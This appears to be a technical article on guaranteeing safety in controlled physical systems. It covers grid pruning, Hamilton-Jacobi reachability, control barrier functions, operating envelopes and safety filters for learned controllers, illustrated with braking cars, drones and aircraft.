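Suppose a program simulates only the centre of each cell, on the grid with 1-metre distance cells and 0.8 m/s speed cells. The speed cell from 4.8 to 5.6 m/s has its centre at 5.2 m/s, where one step of braking covers 0.48 metres. That is less than half a distance cell, so the car stays in the same one. The next step starts from the centre again, and the same thing happens at every lower speed. On the graph, the car therefore stops without moving, so pruning permits 5.6 m/s at 1 metre from the wall. The real car needs 1.96 metres to stop and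 hits the wall at almost 4 m/s, even though the program built the graph from a perfect model of the car.

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues compared the two approaches on a ball that a player must keep bouncing. The player may hit the ball every 0.1 seconds, but a hit works only when the ball is at least 4 metres up, and each bounce removes a random share of the ball's speed. The fatal state is a ball that has stopped. They tested the sampled graphs over a million runs with a player that chose at random among the permitted actions, because a trained player might avoid danger by itself and never test the graph.

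| Cell width | How the program drew edges | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 samples per cell | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 16 samples per cell | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | 16 samples per cell | 19 min | no unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | over-approximation, coarse internal time step | 24 h 30 min | starting state marked |
| 0.01 | over-approximation, fine internal time step | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

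With cells of 0.02, the over-approximation could not prove that any safe strategy exists. Only the 41-hour calculation gives a guarantee, and the ball is an easy case for such calculations because its motion between bounces is linear. The sampled graphs with 16 points per cell have strong statistical support, but only for the runs that the random player produced.

Adding samples can also show that a strategy seemed safe only because the graph was missing edges. In the same experiments, two sample points per dimension gave a seemingly safe strategy for a voltage converter on a coarse grid. A third point per dimension revealed the missing edges, and pruning then marked the starting state as unsafe.

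The sampling method is now part of the verification software UPPAAL. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) states that the sampled graph under-approximates the real transitions. It also discusses systems that leave the grid, as a ball may do if it falls too fast. The user can treat all states outside the grid as safe or as unsafe, but only treating them as unsafe preserves the guarantee without a further argument. For the ball, this means forbidding hits that would make it too fast.

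### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Pruning divides states into marked and unmarked, without showing how close each one is to the boundary. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* gives every state a number instead. It starts from a margin $\ell(x)$, which is negative in the fatal states and for the car is simply the distance $d$. The value of a state $x$ is the worst margin the system will meet in the next $\tau$ seconds if the controller does as well as possible:

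$$V(x,\tau) = \max_{u(\cdot)} \; \min_{0 \le s \le \tau} \ell(x(s))$$

Here $u(\cdot)$ is the whole sequence of control actions, and $x(s)$ is the state that it leads to after $s$ seconds. To calculate $V$, consider a very short time $\delta$. The worst margin is either the present one or the worst that follows after the best action, so approximately

$$V(x,\tau) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \max_u V\big(x + \delta f(x,u),\ \tau - \delta\big)\Big\},$$

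where $f(x,u)$ is the rate at which the state changes. This is the backup from the previous section with the signs reversed, since high values are now good. As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, it becomes the equation that Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, use:

$$\min\big\{\ell - V,\;\; H - \partial_\tau V\big\} = 0, \qquad H = \max_u \nabla V \cdot f(x,u), \qquad V(x,0) = \ell(x)$$

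In the equation, either the present moment is the worst one, so $V = \ell$, or the value changes with the horizon at the rate $H$, the best rate the controller can achieve. If there are disturbances, $H$ also contains a minimum over them, which makes the problem a game like the one on the graph.

For the car, the best action is full braking. The solution is $V = d - v\tau + 4\tau^2$ for horizons too short for the car to stop, and $V = d - v^2/16$ for longer ones. At 20 m/s, the car needs 2.5 seconds to stop, and for horizons at least that long $V = d - 25$, which matches the stopping distance. A value function for a finite horizon guarantees safety only up to that horizon. At the same speed but with a horizon of one second, $V = d - 16$, so a car 17 metres from the wall has a positive value, although it will hit the wall about 0.09 seconds after the horizon ends.

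Programs usually solve the equation on a grid of points, and the computation and memory required grow exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion, or about 8 terabytes at 8 bytes per point. Jang and Xiao put the practical limit at six state variables, fewer than the 13 in a common drone model.

### Wrong safe sets from a perfect model

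A grid solver also introduces errors, because it computes the value only at the grid points and estimates slopes from the differences between neighbours. These estimates become exact only as the spacing approaches zero. Tabbara and colleagues point out that on any actual grid, the computed safe set may be too large or too small. They add that standard grid algorithms for viability kernels have the same problem and may label unsafe states safe.

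Their own method gives correct bounds at every resolution. It combines the margins of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with the over-approximated edges of a tiling. Let $\underline{\ell}(s)$ and $\overline{\ell}(s)$ be bounds below and above the margin everywhere in cell $s$, and let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the cells that the edges for action $a$ lead to. The program starts from these margins and repeats two backups:

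$$\underline{V}(s) \leftarrow \min\Big\{\underline{\ell}(s),\; \max_a \min_{s' \in \Delta(s,a)} \underline{V}(s')\Big\}$$

$$\overline{V}(s) \leftarrow \min\Big\{\overline{\ell}(s),\; \max_a \max_{s' \in \Delta(s,a)} \overline{V}(s')\Big\}$$

The program calculates the lower bound from the worst outcome among the edges and the upper bound from the best. The true value of every state in the cell lies between them if the calculation includes every action the real controller has. If the final lower bound is positive, the whole cell is safe. If the final upper bound is zero or negative, every state in the cell leads to a fatal one. Otherwise, the cell is undecided, and the program can split it and try again. A coarse grid therefore leaves many cells undecided but misclassifies none.

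Tabbara and colleagues tested this on a car that drives at constant speed and can only steer, with a round obstacle in the middle of its area. On a grid of about 1.7 million cells, the method proved 56% of the cells safe and 27% unsafe, and left 17% undecided. They then simulated 1,000 steps from a random state in each cell proved safe, and the margin never fell below its lower bound.

For the harder task of reaching a target without hitting the obstacle, repeated splitting settled between 88% and 97.7% of the state space in systems with two to four variables. With five variables, the program ran out of its 18 GB of memory after settling 11.5%. The method covers only the state at the end of each time step. The test car moves 0.3 length units per step, so it could clip the edge of the obstacle between steps unless the designer slightly enlarges the obstacle in the model.

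An earlier tool, ROCS 2.0, can also compute sets that contain only safe states. The newer method adds a numerical margin for each cell and, when the set of actions is finite, proof that some cells are unsafe. Such proof helps a designer decide whether a finer grid is worth the extra computation, because splitting an unsafe cell will not make it safe.

### Neural networks as value functions

A neural network can represent $V$ without a grid. In the best-known method, DeepReach, the network takes the state and the horizon as inputs, and training adjusts it until the equation nearly holds at millions of sampled points. This works for systems with ten or more variables, but the equation never holds exactly everywhere. The controller brakes too early where the learned value is too low and treats unsafe states as safe where it is too high.

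DeepReach penalises both kinds of error equally. Jang and Xiao proved that, for problems without disturbances, this favours the dangerous kind, which is overestimating the value. A function that satisfies the equation almost everywhere and has the right value at $\tau = 0$ never lies below the true value, but it can lie above it. This is because $V$ often has sharp creases, and ignoring the points on these creases allows additional, overly optimistic solutions to the equation.

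A one-sided condition avoids this. Suppose a smooth function $W$ satisfies two inequalities:

$$W \le \ell \;\text{ everywhere}, \qquad \max_u \nabla W \cdot f(x,u) - \partial_\tau W \ge 0 \;\text{ wherever } W \ge 0$$

If the controller always chooses the action that attains this maximum, then as the remaining horizon shrinks, $W$ changes at the rate on the left of the second inequality, so it never falls. If $W$ starts at zero or above, it stays there, and since the margin is at least as large as $W$, the system never enters a fatal state within the horizon. Mathematicians call such a function a *subsolution*. For the car, $W = d - v^2/10$ is a subsolution because it is based on an underestimate of the braking, 5 m/s², which makes the rate $0.6v$. Using 10 m/s² instead gives $W = d - v^2/20$, whose rate of $-0.2v$ violates the condition.

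*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) trains a network towards a subsolution. The network's form guarantees the first inequality, and a one-sided penalty encourages the second. The paper tests this method on a chase between two aircraft, described by either three relative coordinates or six absolute ones. In the six-coordinate version, DeepReach classified 1.2% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 0.06% for ConDR.

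The learned functions also served as safety filters, which check a controller at run time and override it when the function's value reaches zero. In runs that started from states known to be safe, against a pursuer that had learned to attack, the collision rate fell from 16% without a filter to 9.8% with DeepReach and 7.8% with ConDR. Collisions were still far more frequent than one might expect from the 0.06% of states that were misclassified, probably because the filter steers by the slope of the learned function, which can be wrong even where the sign is right. With three coordinates, ConDR's collision rate was only 0.4%.

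Turning a trained network into a guarantee requires checking the inequality at every point. If no violation exceeds $\delta$, every state whose learned value exceeds $\delta$ times the horizon is safe, so the filter can use this higher threshold. Givens and colleagues estimated $\delta$ from 200,000 random points. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that the bound holds on 99% of the domain, which leaves no bound for the remaining 1%. Jang and Xiao likewise do not claim that their safety theorem applies to the network they trained, though its collision rates were close to zero.

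*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec et al., 2025) checks the whole domain with an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a formula or proves that none exist. The formula describes a point where the network violates the equation by more than a chosen tolerance. If the solver finds such a point, the method retrains the network near it and checks again. If the solver proves that no such point exists, the true value is within a known distance $\varepsilon$ of the learned value everywhere in the domain.

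Solanki and colleagues demonstrated this on a system with one position and one speed, using a network with a single hidden layer of 16 neurons. The first proof, for $\varepsilon = 0.3$, took about 23 minutes. When they lowered $\varepsilon$ to 0.27, the solver found a violation within 22 seconds, and after retraining the proof took 46 minutes. The best bound they reached was 0.243, which took 92 minutes to prove. That bound is rather loose, since the function is only $-0.5$ at the centre of the starting set. They acknowledge that the solver limits the size of network they can check, and ConDR's networks are much larger, with three layers of 512 neurons each.

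*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) also combines training on counterexamples with formal verification. Its procedure learns the system model from sampled data, so a proof applies only to the learned model.

Neural networks can also help when obstacles move, because a grid solution for one arrangement does not apply to the next. Jang and Xiao train a single network that takes the nearby obstacles as an input. It can ignore distant ones because they proved that, if the margin is capped, an obstacle cannot affect the value when its distance from the robot exceeds the cap plus the farthest the robot can travel within the horizon.

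### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* is a formula $h(x)$ that is positive or zero in a chosen safe set and negative outside it. The controller must keep $h$ from falling too fast:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. $h$ can fall quickly far from the boundary but cannot fall at the boundary itself. The inequality implies $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so if $h$ starts above zero, it stays above zero forever.

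For the car, let $h = d - v^2/(2b)$, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. If the car currently brakes at $a$, its distance changes at the rate $-v$ and its speed at the rate $-a$. Therefore

$$\dot h = -v + \frac{v\,a}{b}$$

Substituting this into the inequality and solving for $a$ gives, for a moving car,

$$a \ge b\left(1 - \frac{\alpha h}{v}\right)$$

The right-hand side never exceeds $b$ while $h \ge 0$, so the brakes can always meet the condition, which proves that the set is control-invariant. With $v = 20$, $b = 8$ and $\alpha = 1$, the car may hold its speed at 45 metres, but it must brake at 4 m/s² or more at 35 metres and at the full 8 m/s² at 25 metres. A safety filter can leave the learned policy's command unchanged whenever it satisfies the condition, and otherwise replace it with the nearest command that does. For many systems the condition is linear in the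 control, so a computer can find the nearest command quickly enough at every step.

The hard part is finding $h$. Setting $h = d$ fails because its rate of change is $-v$, which the brakes cannot alter immediately. The condition would then be the speed limit $v \le \alpha d$, and a car already exceeding it may be unable to slow down in time. A suitable $h$ must account for everything the system can still do, as the value function does. With $b = 8$, the formula for $h$ is exactly the car's Hamilton-Jacobi value over a long horizon. For more complicated systems, a designer can use a learned subsolution as the barrier, as Jang and Xiao do, but its guarantee depends on the checks described above.

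The proof also assumes that the controller can adjust the brakes continuously. Suppose it acts only every 0.1 seconds and the designer has chosen $\alpha = 20$. At 26 metres and 20 m/s, $h$ is 1 and the condition permits the car to hold its speed. One step later the car is at 24 metres and can no longer stop in time. With $\alpha$ no larger than 10, this cannot happen while the car brakes or holds its speed, because $h$ cannot fall below zero before the next decision. A car that accelerates needs an additional margin, as does one whose real brakes are weaker than $b$, a case covered later under model error.

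## Why must the operating envelope leave out fatal states?

All of these methods produce a safe set and a rule for staying inside it. The rule doesn't help a system that starts outside the set. Designers therefore have to state the *operating envelope*, which is the starting states and the conditions of load, weather and disturbance for which their guarantee holds. If the envelope includes a fatal or lead-to-fatal state, the guarantee is false for that state, and no improvement to the controller can make it true.

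### The proof needs a place to start

The guarantee is a proof by induction over time steps. With $s_t$ for the state after $t$ steps, it has two parts:

- **Base case:** $s_0 \in S_{\text{safe}}$.
- **Inductive step:** if $s_t \in S_{\text{safe}}$, the controller's action leads to some $s_{t+1} \in S_{\text{safe}}$, whichever outcome occurs.

Pruning and its continuous counterparts establish the inductive step. The base case requires the envelope $E$ to satisfy $E \subseteq S_{\text{safe}}$.

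Suppose the designer of the car on the ten-cell grid specifies an envelope with a distance of at least 3 cells from the wall and a speed of at most 3. It contains 32 states. None is fatal, and all are safe except $(3,3)$, which pruning marked as lead-to-fatal. No policy can guarantee safety from this state. Either raising the minimum distance to 4 cells or lowering the maximum speed to 2 removes it and leaves only safe states in the envelope.

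The car does not have to stay inside the envelope after it starts. From $(4,3)$, braking takes it to $(2,2)$, which is closer than 4 cells but still in the safe set. An alarm that sounded whenever the distance fell below 4 would go off during a correct emergency stop. If the designer wants the car never to come closer than 4 cells, they must mark every state with $d \le 3$ as fatal and prune again. The car then needs 4, 5 and 7 cells at speeds 1, 2 and 3.

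### Four ways an envelope can fail

Designers often include lead-to-fatal states by accident, because they limit each variable separately while safety depends on the combination. On the continuous dry road, the limits "at least 20 metres away and at most 20 m/s" allow a car to be 20 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, but a car at that distance can stop in time only if it is doing less than 17.9 m/s.

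An envelope can also fail because the fatal function leaves out a hazard. Suppose a lorry is parked on the grid five cells from the wall, and nobody has marked it. A car at speed 3 can no longer stop in time from 6, 7 or 8 cells from the wall, so the mistake affects more than the lorry's own cell. All three of those states lie in the repaired envelope. A sensor that detects obstacles during the drive helps only if its range exceeds the stopping distance.

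The system may also leave the region that the model describes. The grid has speeds from 0 to 3, so if the road slopes downhill and the car reaches speed 4, the table of permitted actions has no row for it. The usual remedy is to treat everything outside the region as fatal. Mannucci and colleagues similarly delete every action that might carry their simulated drone or aircraft out of the modelled region. But this works only if the model includes the slope. Otherwise the graph has no arrow leading out of the region for pruning to remove, and the envelope must be restricted to level roads.

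Finally, the controller may check only a few steps ahead, so that an action passes the check although it makes a crash unavoidable later.

### Looking a few steps ahead

Many controllers use *model predictive control* instead of computing a safe set. At each step they simulate several plans of $N$ actions, choose one that avoids fatal states, carry out its first action and then plan again.

A car at $(6,3)$ plans two steps ahead. The plan "hold the speed, then brake" takes it through $(3,3)$ and $(1,2)$. Neither state is fatal, so the car accepts the plan and holds its speed. At $(3,3)$ it plans again, but every two-step plan hits the wall.

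A check is *recursively feasible* if, whenever some plan passes it now, some plan will also pass it at the next step. The two-step check lacks this property. Looking three steps ahead would be enough on this grid, because every lead-to-fatal state there leads to a crash within two steps, and the car needs one step to enter such a state. In general, a designer must work out how long a crash can take once it is unavoidable before knowing how many steps are enough. For the car that travels at 20 m/s and chooses ten times a second, it can take 25 steps. A drone that needs ten minutes to fly back to its charger can't get there once it has less than ten minutes of charge left, so its crash can take 6,000 steps.

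The standard solution is to require every plan to end in a *safe end set* $Z$, a control-invariant set without fatal states. For the car, $Z$ could be all the states in which it is parked in front of the wall. Suppose the plan $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{N-1}$ avoids fatal states and ends in $Z$. After the car carries out $a_0$, the remaining actions still take it to $Z$. Because $Z$ is control-invariant, the car can add one more action that keeps it there. The result is a new $N$-action plan that passes the check, so the controller always has a plan to follow.

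The argument also works for an uncertain model, provided the model is sound, meaning that the real outcome is always one the model allows. The original plan was safe for every allowed outcome, so it was safe for the real one. The only change is that the last action may have to depend on where in $Z$ the car ends up, so the designer supplies a backup policy for $Z$ instead of a fixed action.

The induction now relies on the existence of a passing plan. The operating envelope is therefore the set of states from which the controller can find a plan that reaches $Z$ in $N$ steps, and a short lookahead makes this set small. If $Z$ contains only states where the car is parked and $N = 2$, a car that starts at rest can never go faster than speed 1, because accelerating from 1 to 2 and then stopping would take three steps. Reaching speed 3 requires $N = 4$. A larger $Z$ reduces the lookahead needed,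 and if $Z$ is the whole safe set, a single step is enough.

### The Delft experiments

In 2016, Mannucci and colleagues at Delft University of Technology published an early example of a controller that looked a few steps ahead without a safe end set. They wanted a learning controller that could explore without knowing in advance where the fatal states were or exactly how the machine would respond.

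An *interval model* described the machine. For example, it put the drone's acceleration between 0.24 and 0.6 m/s². A tiled graph built from this model had edges for every value in the interval. A warning signal indicated to the controller whether there was danger within a known distance, but not in which direction.

At each step, the controller considered *commands* that held one action for three to five steps. It used the graph to predict every tile where a command might end, scored these tiles, and carried out the first step of the best command. Mannucci and colleagues compared two ways of scoring:

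- The *operative metric* gives a tile the value 1 if the system has visited it, 0 if the sensors have found it safe, −100 if it is unknown and −1,000,000 if it may be fatal. A command's score is the average over all the tiles where it might end.
- The *proximity metric* prefers commands that end close to tiles the system has already visited, and subtracts points if the predicted tiles are widely spread. Because it ignores danger, a separate check discards or heavily penalises commands that might be unsafe.

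The average is a weaker safeguard than the backup on a pruned graph, which scores an action by its worst outcome. If one of 10,000 predicted tiles may be fatal and the rest are safe, the command scores about −100, the same as a command that leads only to unknown tiles. When fewer tiles are predicted, the penalty dominates the average, but it still only ranks commands without forbidding any.

The drone had to fly for 300 steps of half a second in a room 10 metres square, with sensors that detected walls within 2.5 metres. The aircraft had to stay within 80 feet of its starting altitude for 600 steps of a tenth of a second and keep its angle of attack between −15° and 12°. Its controller could move only the elevator, the control surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down, and had an estimate of the elevator's strength accurate only to within 5%. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a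 master's thesis from the same university, Nunes (2019) repeated both tasks with 100 runs for each metric.

| Task | Metric | Runs completed, Mannucci and colleagues | Runs completed, Nunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | operative | 100% | 99% |
| Drone | proximity | 44% | 7% |
| Aircraft | operative | 15.7% | 54% |
| Aircraft | proximity | 22% | 90% |

A drone that chose actions at random lasted 19 steps on average, so the operative metric's result is impressive. The short lookahead probably did little harm in this task because it was long enough to cover a complete escape. A five-step command lasts 2.5 seconds, in which the drone turns more than 110° even at the model's slowest turning rate of 45° per second. It needs to turn only 90° to go from flying straight at a wall to flying alongside it.

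With the proximity metric, the drone either settled into a constant turn, which was safe but left most of the room unexplored, or slowed down and drifted towards a wall, where it sometimes reversed too late.

### Why the aircraft ran out of safe commands

An aircraft's elevator affects altitude only indirectly. It changes how fast the nose pitches, which changes the angle of attack, which gradually bends the flight path and finally changes the altitude. The controller looked no more than half a second ahead.

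In a typical run with the operative metric, the aircraft slowly sank. The controller did not correct this, because every prediction still ended at a safe altitude. As the aircraft approached the lower limit, the five-step commands became unsafe first, and the controller switched to shorter ones. After about 13.5 seconds no safe command was left, so the controller chose at random, and the aircraft soon broke a limit. Runs averaged 154 steps with the operative metric, 350 with the proximity metric, and 60 with random actions.

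The inductive step failed because the controller never required a command to end in a state where another safe command would be available. The model and the starting state did not cause the failure, since the elevator's true strength always lay within the interval and the aircraft started in level flight in the middle of the permitted range.

However, an aircraft may still be recoverable when the controller finds no safe command. At 300 feet per second and a descent angle of 2°, the aircraft loses about 1 foot per step, but the graph must allow for a drop into the next tile each time, and the tiles were 6.4 feet high. After five steps, the prediction can therefore extend 32 feet below the aircraft, when the real loss is about 5 feet. The controller may have rejected commands that would have saved the aircraft. It then took a random action, whereas a backup policy, such as a steady climb back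 to the starting altitude, might have saved the aircraft.

Looking further ahead on the same graph might not have helped, because the predictions spread at every step until all of them include an altitude limit. Pruning the graph might also have failed, because the tiles are so much larger than the movement in one step that an opponent can make a nearly level aircraft sink by a whole tile each time. The opponent kept the braking car from slowing down in the same way on the first grid in the previous section.

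Nunes's results support the view that the size of the predicted sets matters. He replaced the intervals in the aircraft task with ellipsoids, whose size he estimated from 50 trial actions. The share of runs completed then fell from 54% to 11% with the operative metric, but only from 90% to 85% with the proximity metric. The operative metric depends more on the predicted set because it averages over every tile inside that set. Computing it also took 0.33 seconds for each 0.1-second step, which is too slow for a real aircraft.

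The two studies' results differ by far more than would be expected by chance, although their published settings are almost identical, and Nunes does not explain why. Implementation details evidently have a large effect on these rates. In both studies, the operative metric is better for the drone and the proximity metric is better for the aircraft. The drone had a perfect record in the first study and succeeded in 99 of 100 runs in the second.

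### Backups and later work from the same group

The group had already tried a method closer to recursive feasibility in *SHERPA* (Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues, 2015). The algorithm takes an action only if it can find a *backup*, a sequence of actions that would then bring the system back near a state it has visited before. If it finds no such action after a set number of attempts, it carries out the backup it already has.

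The visited states serve as the safe end set. If a backup returned the system to exactly an earlier state, the system could repeat the loop forever, and a loop without fatal states proves safety, as in the TarjanSafe search. Returning *near* an earlier state proves less, because a car that comes back to the same place slightly faster may no longer be able to stop, and small differences can add up over many loops.

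Nunes tested SHERPA on a simulated drone in a room 3 metres wide and 2 metres high, with a policy that proposed random actions. Over 10,000 runs, the drone lasted 148 steps on average without SHERPA and 172 with it. When he extended the lookahead from five steps to ten, the average rose to 216. Most crashes happened because the drone had built up more momentum than its limited thrust could stop. Even the longer lookahead did not always detect these lead-to-fatal states in time.

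*Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues, 2018) reports a better result, with SHERPA avoiding the dangerous states in a simplified drone task. For systems that SHERPA cannot handle, the paper adds OptiSHERPA, which uses safety metrics, and demonstrates it on aircraft altitude control. SHERPA can also protect a controller while it learns. *Reinforcement Learning based Algorithm with Safety Handling and Risk Perception* (Shyamsundar, Mannucci and van Kampen, 2016) combined it with a standard learning method, and after 5,000 iterations the learned values were within 10% of the best possible ones.

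Mannucci and colleagues also proposed pruning the graph. *Safe Curriculum Learning for Primary Flight Control* (Pollack, 2019) describes how pruning removes dead ends round by round, which supplies the inductive step that the 2016 controller lacked.

### The price of a small envelope

A designer can always make the guarantee true by shrinking the envelope, but the result may be useless. In the extreme case, the envelope contains only parked cars. Even a sensible simplification can exclude safe states. On the ten-cell grid, the rule "at least 4 cells away" is easy to state and check, but it covers only 28 of the 36 safe states, leaving out, for example, a car standing still 3 cells from the wall.

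Adding a condition can make the envelope larger. If the envelope covers only dry roads, the car needs 25 metres instead of 40 to stop from 20 m/s, but the designer now needs a way to detect a wet road.

Engineers define such limits formally in both aviation and automated driving. An aircraft's *flight envelope* is the range of speeds, altitudes, loads and angles of attack at which it can fly safely. In automated driving, the *operational design domain* is the set of conditions the manufacturer designed the system for, such as road types, speeds, weather and times of day.

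Neither list is enough for the base case, because neither describes the whole state. A car travelling at 60 km/h on a dry motorway may be well within its operational design domain but only 10 metres behind a stationary lorry, when it needs 17 metres to stop. An aircraft can be within every limit on speed and load while flying up a valley too narrow to turn around in. A complete envelope must combine the list of conditions with a safe set for those conditions.

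Loss of control in flight accounted for up to 23% of fatal aircraft accidents between 2002 and 2011, according to *Safe maneuvering envelope estimation based on a physical approach*. Researchers therefore try to calculate which manoeuvres are safe for the aircraft in its present condition, since ice or a jammed rudder can make the published limits wrong. One common definition of the safe envelope includes the states that the aircraft can reach from steady flight and from which it can return to steady flight. This definition uses steady flight as the safe end set.

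A person or system must also monitor the envelope's boundary. Balachandran and Atkins designed a watchdog for aircraft that normally just monitors the flight but overrides the controls when loss of control threatens. Waiting longer to override gives the crew more chance to recover without help, but raises the risk that recovery is already impossible when the watchdog takes over. The thesis *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control* adds a safety layer to a learning controller to keep the aircraft within preset limits. The layer can work only if the aircraft is still controllable at those limits.

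Conditions can also change during a trip, and the new conditions need a base case of their own. Suppose the car is doing 20 m/s at 30 metres from the wall when the dry road suddenly becomes wet. The state was safe on the dry road, but the car now needs 40 metres to stop and will crash. If the car instead had about 1.1 seconds' warning at that point, it could brake at 8 m/s² while the road was still dry. It would then be doing 11.5 m/s at just over 13 metres from the wall, which is enough room to stop in the wet.

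When the driver is the backup, the warning has to come much earlier. Under United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. At 60 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in that time. The system must therefore alert the driver well before it reaches the end of its domain, and the car has to remain in the safe set until the driver responds or the car has stopped. The system can give this much notice of roadworks marked on a map, but it may not be able to for a cloudburst. If the road can become wet without warning, the car has to keep the 40-metre distance even when the road is dry.

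## How is a learned policy kept safe or repaired?

A learned policy may steer a system out of the safe set even when the designer knows that set exactly, because training for reward guarantees nothing about states that training didn't visit. The reward may also encourage a crash. *Gimitest* (2026) gives the example of a spacecraft that hits the ground at high speed because its reward put too much weight on landing fast.

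As the first section explained, even a large penalty for crashing may not be enough to prevent crashes. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) trained five controllers to keep a car from hitting the one in front. The controllers earned up to 10 points per step for gentle driving and lost 2,000 for a collision. In 1,000 test runs of each controller, between 12% and 33% ended in a collision. Repaired versions of the same controllers had no collisions in the same test, so the collisions were avoidable. The repaired controllers also earned more reward, averaging 3,861 points instead of 2,434. The original controllers therefore crashed because training had failed to find a better policy, not because crashing let them earn more reward.

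Engineers can place a filter between the network and the machine, test the network to find its mistakes, or verify it mathematically and change the actions that fail.

### Safety filters

A *safety filter*, or *shield*, checks each action before the machine carries it out. If every possible next state lies in the safe set, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes an action that keeps the machine in the set. Such an action always exists because the set is control-invariant.

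*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) compares ways of correcting an action. *Masking* removes the unsafe actions before the network chooses, as pruning does. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe choice for a safe action, such as one from a fallback controller or random sampling. *Projection* picks the safe action closest to the network's choice, as in the filters based on control barrier functions. Masking requires a complete list of the safe actions in the current state, while replacement and projection only have to check one action and find one substitute, which often takes less computation.

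### Simulating an escape at every step

A filter can look up a stored safe set only if somebody was able to compute it. For a car that may meet obstacles in any arrangement, the set would have to cover every arrangement. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, avoids this by checking only the situation the machine is in. The method needs a backup policy, such as full braking, and a safe end set, such as the states in which the car is parked clear of any obstacle. At each step, the filter does the following:

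1. It simulates the network's action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to $N$ steps.
3. If the simulation reaches the safe end set without passing through a fatal state, the filter allows the network's action. Otherwise, it takes the backup policy's action.

Suppose the car is doing 20 m/s on the dry road and the network always holds the car's speed. At 28 metres from the wall, holding the speed leads to 26 metres, and the simulated car can still stop from there. At 26 metres, it leads to 24, where the simulated car can no longer stop in time, so the filter brakes. It keeps braking until the speed has fallen to 9.6 m/s, when it lets the network hold the speed for one more step. The car stops 4 centimetres from the wall.

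Like planning with a safe end set, the filter keeps the machine safe because a machine that starts with an escape always has one. If the filter allows the network's action, the simulation has just found an escape from the next state. Otherwise, the backup policy continues the escape the machine already had. The filter only has to simulate one plan, while the planner has to search for one.

The backup policy's route to the end set needs no separate proof, because the simulation checks it every time. Bastani suggests that the backup policy can be a trained network. A poor one makes the filter intervene more often but does not make it unsafe. The end set does need a proof, which can be difficult. A parked car stays parked, but a pole balanced on a cart tips over at the slightest disturbance. For unstable systems like the pole, Bastani adds a feedback controller and computes a region around the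 balance point where the controller provably keeps the system safe. The proof requires polynomial dynamics. For other systems, Bastani uses a polynomial approximation, which is very accurate near the balance point but loses the formal guarantee.

The method also assumes that the simulation predicts the motion exactly and that the sensors locate every obstacle. Its computing time grows in proportion to $N$, and if time runs out, the filter can safely use the backup policy.

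### An override in service on the F-16

Since 2014, the F-16 fighter has carried an override that works on a similar principle, but it overrides a human pilot instead of a learned policy. A pilot may lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or focus too long on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flight into the ground in an undamaged aircraft caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts such a collision from the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain. At the last instant, it carries out a fixed backup policy, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g.

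One of Air Combat Command's design requirements is that the system should activate only when it has to. An override that interrupted ordinary low flying would interfere with the mission.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, perhaps because the two undated pages were written at different times. The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 flights into terrain. This record is impressive but does not guarantee hard avoidance, because the pilot can override the system and an error in the map or the measured position can make its prediction wrong. A count of saves also leaves out unnecessary interventions and collisions the system failed to prevent.

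### Does a filter make the policy perform worse?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a filter need not hinder learning or lower the reward a policy can finally reach, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. The theorem concerns a *perfect* filter, which uses the largest safe set and changes an action only if that action might lead out of the set. The policy trains with the filter in place, so the filter is effectively part of its environment. If the policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in that environment, then the policy and filter together come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

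The central step is to show that the two best returns are equal:

$$\sup_{\text{all } \pi} V_{\text{filtered}}^{\pi}(s) \;=\; \sup_{\text{safe } \pi} V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ from state $s$. The left side cannot be larger, because with the filter in place every policy carries out only safe actions. It cannot be smaller either, because a perfect filter leaves a safe policy's actions unchanged.

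The theorem assumes that training starts in the safe set, rewards are bounded, and neither the dynamics nor the filter changes over time. Under these conditions, any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges with the filter. Nobody has a general proof that training with large neural networks converges, even without the filter.

Real filters are rarely perfect. The grid of 1-metre cells in an earlier section allows a speed of 20 m/s only at distances of 38 metres or more, although 25 metres would be enough. A policy that uses this filter can do no better than the best policy that keeps the longer distance.

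Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In one task, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal without hitting any of four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall. One filter used a learned safety value. The other simulated taking the proposed action and then following a learned fallback policy until the robot stopped, much as model predictive shielding does.

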